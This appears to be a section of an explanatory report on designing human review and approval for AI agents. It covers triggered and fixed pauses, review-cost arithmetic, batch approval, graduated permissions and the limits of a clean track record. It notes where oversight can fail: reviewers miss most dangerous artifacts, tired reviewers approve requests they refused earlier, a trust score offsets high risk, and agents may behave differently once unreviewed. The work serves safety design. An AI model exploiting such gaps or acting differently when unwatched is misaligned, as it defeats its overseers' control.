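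Now suppose a trigger flags 90% of the dangerous artifacts and 5% of the safe ones. Reviewers review 18 dangerous artifacts and 49 safe ones, which takes about 17 hours. If they have time to concentrate and catch 60% of the dangerous ones they review, they stop about 11. About nine get through, including two that nobody reviewed.

| Policy | Artifacts reviewed | Review hours | Dangerous artifacts that pass |
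|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, 14% catch rate | 1,000 | 250 | 17.2 |
| Review flagged artifacts, 60% catch rate | 67 | 17 | 9.2 |
| Review everything, 60% catch rate | 1,000 | 250 | 8.0 |

The result reverses in the last row, which assumes reviewers could keep up a 60% catch rate across all 1,000 artifacts. Reviewing everything would then let fewer dangerous artifacts through, because the two that the trigger misses would also get a review. With these numbers, the fixed policy is safer whenever its reviewers catch more than 54% of dangerous artifacts, since the trigger flags 90% of them and reviewers catch 60% of those. If the fixed policy's reviewers catch only 14%, a trigger that flags as few as a quarter of the dangerous artifacts would still do better.

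The 14% and 60% are close to the results of the earlier coding and personal-assistant experiments. Bad actions were common in the personal-assistant experiment. In this example, only 2% of all artifacts are dangerous, but 27% of the flagged ones are, so reviewers are more likely to approach 60% on the flagged artifacts than on the whole set. Neither experiment shows that they would reach it.

Reviewing everything at 60% stops 1.2 more dangerous artifacts a month than the trigger does, but takes another 233 hours of work. That labour costs about $23,000 at $100 an hour, and if reviewers also wrongly hold 5% of safe artifacts, at $2,000 each, the extra false holds cost another $93,000. Each additional catch then costs about $97,000, before counting delays. That would be worth paying to stop a fault that causes a $500,000 loss, but not a bug on an internal web page. It would be difficult to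 find people who can stay alert enough to maintain 60% for 250 hours a month.

Random checks of unflagged artifacts can find dangerous ones that a trigger missed, but this is slow when dangerous artifacts are rare. Reviewing 50 of the 933 unflagged artifacts each month would take 12.5 hours and, at a 60% catch rate, find a dangerous one about every 16 months. Planting known dangerous artifacts ahead of the trigger would measure its miss rate much sooner.

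### Combining fixed and triggered pauses

An operator can put a fixed pause at the irreversible step and use triggers elsewhere. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 artifacts reach that step each month, including 10 of the 20 dangerous ones. Reviewing all 100 and using the trigger for the other 900 takes about 38 hours. If reviewers catch 60% of the dangerous artifacts they see, 8.6 get through, compared with 9.2 under the trigger alone.

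The improvement, which looks small, comes entirely from catching artifacts whose harm nobody could undo. Each additional catch takes 36 review hours, compared with 194 when reviewing everything. This advantage depends on dangerous artifacts being concentrated at the irreversible step. If only two of the 20 were there, each additional catch would also take about 194 hours.

Some systems already combine the two kinds of pause. *PegasusAI Studio* requires the user's approval to submit a workflow to run, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. The exception is its "autopilot" level, at which the agent acts without confirmation. *The Agentic Company OS* requires approval for legal commitments, hiring decisions and large refunds, however well the agent has performed on other tasks.

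The fixed reviewer can also be software. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics laboratory in which people set the operating limits in advance and a safety agent must approve every experiment. People then focus mainly on setting the limits, so a limit set too high could let every later experiment go wrong.

#### Approving a batch at once

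One approval can also cover a batch of similar artifacts, as the campaign card does in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. Software checks the measurement method before the researcher sees the card. If the researcher refuses, nothing enters the instrument's queue, and the agent can revise the plan and ask again. An operator may want to limit repeated requests, since a tired reviewer could eventually approve a plan she has already refused. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, for example, stops Codex after repeated denials.

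If the 1,000 artifacts came in 20 batches of 50 and each batch took an hour to review, the whole review would take 20 hours instead of 250. But one mistaken limit can affect all 50 artifacts in a batch, so batch approval is best for reversible work, with software checking each artifact against the limits.

The limits have to be specific. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve all actions of that type for the session. A type of action can include far more than the user had in mind, as the "python" rule did. The laboratory's card is safer because it lists the samples and sets a maximum.

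### Giving an agent more freedom after a good record

Operators often want to relax review once an agent has worked safely for a while. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes relaxing it one skill at a time. The agent starts by observing, and a person has to authorise its first promotion. Each later promotion requires both evidence that the agent is good at that skill and a person's recorded approval. If quality falls, the system withdraws the permission automatically. A laboratory agent could gain permission to choose measurements but still need approval for every synthesis.

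*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, based on attributes such as a safety certification or a good reputation score. Permissions in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure would depend on the risk, and agents would lose access if their trust measures fell too low. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly separates what an agent may do from what it can do. It predicts that most real applications will stay at or below the level where agents act under supervision and people can interrupt them and reverse the results.

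A scoring formula can blur the distinction between a trustworthy agent and a safe action. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a policy that moves an agent between six levels of authority according to a score:

score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each input runs from 0 to 1. An agent with perfect trust and stability scores 0.6 even when risk is at its maximum, the same as an agent with trust of 0.6, perfect stability and no risk. A good record can therefore offset high risk. The simulation doesn't assign real permissions to the levels, and an operator who did so would need a separate rule requiring a pause before any irreversible action, whatever the score.

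#### What a clean record proves

A clean record is good evidence against common failures but not against rare ones. By the rule given earlier, if 1,000 artifacts have no serious fault, the operator can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below 0.3%. If the operator can't accept more than one fault in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean artifacts. At 1,000 a month, that takes two and a half years, by which time the operator will probably have replaced the model.

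The record also depends on someone noticing the faults. Suppose a pipeline makes one dangerous artifact a month and its reviewers catch 14% of them. Unless the harm is discovered some other way, there is a 16% chance that the pipeline will have a clean record after a year. Relaxing review because of that record would mean relaxing it because the reviewers missed all twelve artifacts.

Ordinary work may also contain too few dangerous situations to test an agent properly. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases for their safety tests because OpenAI's internal traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios". Synthetic cases can fill some of this gap, but only for dangers that someone has thought of. They also report that the automatic reviewer's growing share of use inside OpenAI gives them more confidence in it, but this growth mainly shows that staff find it convenient.

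An agent may also behave differently once review stops. *Agentic Laboratories of the Future* distinguishes between showing that a system helps a scientist and showing that it can act without case-by-case review. A system can prove helpful because the scientist corrects its mistakes. Showing that it can act alone requires assessing how it behaves when nobody is checking, including how it fails and whether it recognises its limits. Before giving the agent control of the robot, an operator could let it make decisions in a simulated laboratory and later compare them with a chemist's.

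The paper also argues that autonomy should apply only within a declared scope, such as the assays, instruments and samples that the laboratory has tested. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that fixed permissions are a poor fit for agents whose tools and conditions change as they work, especially if the agent learns or modifies itself after approval. A new model or instrument should therefore return the agent to closer review until it has built up a record under the new conditions.
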